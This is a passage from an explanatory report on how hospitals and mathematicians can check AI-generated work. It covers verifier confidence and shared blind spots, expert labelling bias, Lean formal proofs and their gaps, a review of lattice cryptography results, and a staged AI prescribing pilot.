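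| A sample of cases all the verifiers accept | Finding the verifiers' shared blind spots | Shared errors outside the sample |

The best-known method for handling uncertain cases is *Trust or Escalate* by Jung and colleagues. Kohli describes it as using one model's confidence to decide when to pass a case to a person, with provable guarantees. The guarantees cover how often accepted verdicts agree with people on average, so the model can still make a confident mistake about a particular patient.

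Dorner and colleagues point out that leaving out the cases where the verifier is unsure can also distort a generator's score. Suppose the verifier is unsure about 200 of the 1,000 summaries, and the generator got 120 of those right and 780 of the other 800. Counting only the 800 gives the generator a score of 97.5%, although its true accuracy is 90%. The hospital can avoid this by having doctors judge the other 200 and including their verdicts in the total.

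A common way to measure confidence is to run the verifier several times and see whether its verdict changes. Zhang and Martinez tested this by having seven open models each judge 250 answers ten times under three prompts. On the balanced set, where about half the answers were right, ten verdicts contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If a verifier accepts a summary ten times out of ten, the hospital should treat that as little more than one acceptance.

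Researchers can also get error rates wrong when they estimate them from repeated verdicts without labels. A standard method that assumes the verdicts are independent produced 95% intervals for false acceptances that missed the true value in all 42 settings. The intervals from a version that allowed for correlation between verdicts included the true value 90% of the time on the balanced set.

Disagreement between different models is a better warning sign, but it can't reveal an error that they all make. To find such errors, a doctor has to read summaries that every verifier accepted. This reading can be more efficient if the shared errors follow a pattern. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong about how two sentences related, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. An auditor who noticed this could read more of the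 unanimous "contradiction" verdicts.

The hospital can combine these methods. In the first example, the verifier rejected 115 of the 1,000 summaries, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. If a careful doctor read all 115 and a random 100 of the 885 accepted summaries, they would find about 73 wrong ones. A random sample of 215 from all 1,000 would include only about 22.

The 100 accepted summaries also show roughly how many errors are getting through. If three of them are wrong, the hospital can estimate that about 27 of the 885 are, though this is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 75. The hospital should record the random readings separately from the others, because prediction-powered inference is valid only if the labelled items are chosen at random, or with known probabilities that the calculation takes into account.

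A more ambitious system would automatically choose between the doctor's verdict and the model's, but the rules Shi and colleagues tried did no better, on average, than the stronger of the two alone.

### Why should experts record their verdict first?

People tend to move towards a suggested answer, as the Greek teachers and the radiologists did. When the experts' verdicts are also used as labels to evaluate the verifier, this tendency makes the verifier look better than it is.

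Suppose the doctors label 200 summaries, 20 of which are wrong, and the verifier accepted six of those 20. If the doctors see the verifier's approvals and go along with three of the six, they will mark only 17 summaries as wrong, 14 of which the verifier rejected. Its apparent rejection rate rises from 70% to 82%, and the corrected score rises from 90% to 91.5%. Collecting more labels this way would make the hospital more confident in the inflated figures.

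In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form showed people the AI judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls the labels towards the verdict.

The doctors should therefore record a verdict and a reason before they see the verifier's. They can then look at its objections and change their minds, as long as the hospital keeps both their first and revised verdicts. They also shouldn't know why they are reading a particular summary. If the verifier rejected every summary in the pile, they know its verdict before they start, so the hospital should mix in some that it accepted.

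### What can tests, databases and proof assistants check?

A program with fixed rules can answer some questions without a doctor or an AI verifier. The hospital could use one to add up the stroke score and compare it with the figure in the draft. Another could search the patient's coded diagnoses for a stroke and flag any summary that leaves it out. These programs cost almost nothing to run, and they don't share a language model's typical errors.

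However, mechanical checks cover only what someone thought to include. The database search would miss a stroke that appears only in an old letter and has no code. Software tests likewise miss errors on inputs nobody tried, such as the refund in the billing program.

A proof assistant, a program that checks whether a mathematical proof follows from its starting assumptions, can cover every case at once. The most widely used one in recent AI work is Lean. People normally skip obvious steps when they write a proof, but as Anthropic explains in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Lean requires every one. Formalizing a proof, or translating it into this form, used to take people years. AI agents can now do it in days or weeks, and it doesn't matter if they make mistakes along the way, because Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step.

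Checking a proof in Lean is much stronger than asking a second model for its opinion. How well the proof is written doesn't affect the result, and Lean has no training data that could bias it toward familiar proofs. Lean can still have bugs. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports one that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to rule out false proofs.

### What did Lean find in published mathematics?

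In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that company staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

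The work exposed errors in the published record that human readers had missed or left uncorrected. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published arguments that were more significant. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it by a different route.

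The specialists were right that the classification holds, even though some of their published arguments were faulty. Axiom still relied on mathematicians on its staff, and it is consulting experts in group theory on the list of errors.

### Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

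for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, but nobody could prove it. Accidentally adding a condition that no number can meet is more dangerous, because the statement becomes trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

An expert in Lean can spot the problem with zero in seconds, but other statements are much harder to read. According to Xena, the formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and considers Axiom's success in proving the statement to be the strongest evidence that it is correct. This is reasonable, because if a definition left a group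 off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. But an overly broad definition would lengthen the list without making the theorem harder to prove, so experts still need to read the definitions.

A formal proof sometimes covers less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counted about 38 papers, out of 290 with code, whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI didn't claim otherwise, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result.

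The written argument can also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a difference in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem. But it doesn't show that the written argument is valid, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from that argument or reuse part of it.

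Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This suggests that the last step, comparing the formal statement with the intended one, can't be fully automated. The result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking a particular theorem.

### What did cryptographers add to the Lean proofs?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Lean had checked the proofs, but most people wanted to know whether their encrypted data was still safe, and the check didn't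 settle that.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of cryptographers, some of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two current US standards. The attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be much too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

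The attack is still an important discovery because, for certain lattices, the computation it needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as a number called the degree increases. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree fixed at 256 and become more secure by adding components. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack gains its advantage only at degrees far larger than any in the standards. A proof about very large inputs can be correct without having any immediate effect on the sizes people use.

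The panel also gave advice that a proof could not provide. It expects the attack to improve. It recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining different kinds of encryption, and designing systems so that one method can quickly replace another. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

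Richard DeMillo similarly writes in *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), on the blog Number 10, that a formal proof can be correct without matching every claim in the published papers. Someone has to compare the two, as with the OpenAI papers.

The panel of cryptographers used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the resources it would require, so its review was not entirely independent of AI. Relying on AI here was probably a sensible use of limited time, since the attack is so far from practical that even a large error in the estimate wouldn't change the conclusion.

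### How can a hospital hand over checking in stages?

A pilot in Utah shows how experts can gradually check less of an AI's work. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

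The approval stage can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, but the later reviews can only find it afterwards. Late discovery is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a blood thinner, so the short list of treatments is an important part of the design.

The numbers are too small to rule out rare errors. If physicians found no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if they found none in 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. These figures assume that physicians notice every mistake. If they noticed only 44%, as the reviewers in the teaching-video study did, the 0.6% would rise to about 1.4%. Physicians who see the AI's choice before approving it are also likely to be influenced by it, so a high approval rate is weaker evidence than equally high agreement between the AI and physicians who chose prescriptions without seeing its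 answer.

A hospital that copied this design for discharge summaries should decide in advance what would make it return to full review. Obvious reasons include an error that could have seriously harmed a patient and a new version of the generator or verifier, because earlier results may not apply to the new version.

### Who is responsible for an error?

Reducing the number of checks doesn't transfer responsibility to the AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license doctors in the United States. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it said that physicians remain responsible for their use of AI and should be able to explain why they followed its advice. This is guidance for state boards, not law. It is fairly easy to apply when a cardiologist signs a discharge summary, but harder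 when an AI issues a prescription that no physician has read.

Accountability also doesn't make a physician better at finding errors. If a hospital gives a cardiologist one minute to approve each summary, the cardiologist may be held responsible for a missed stroke that would have taken ten minutes to find. The managers who choose the verifier, decide which summaries doctors read and set the time for each one have at least as much influence as the cardiologist over whether the error reaches the patient. A hospital should record who made those decisions, as well as who signed the summary.
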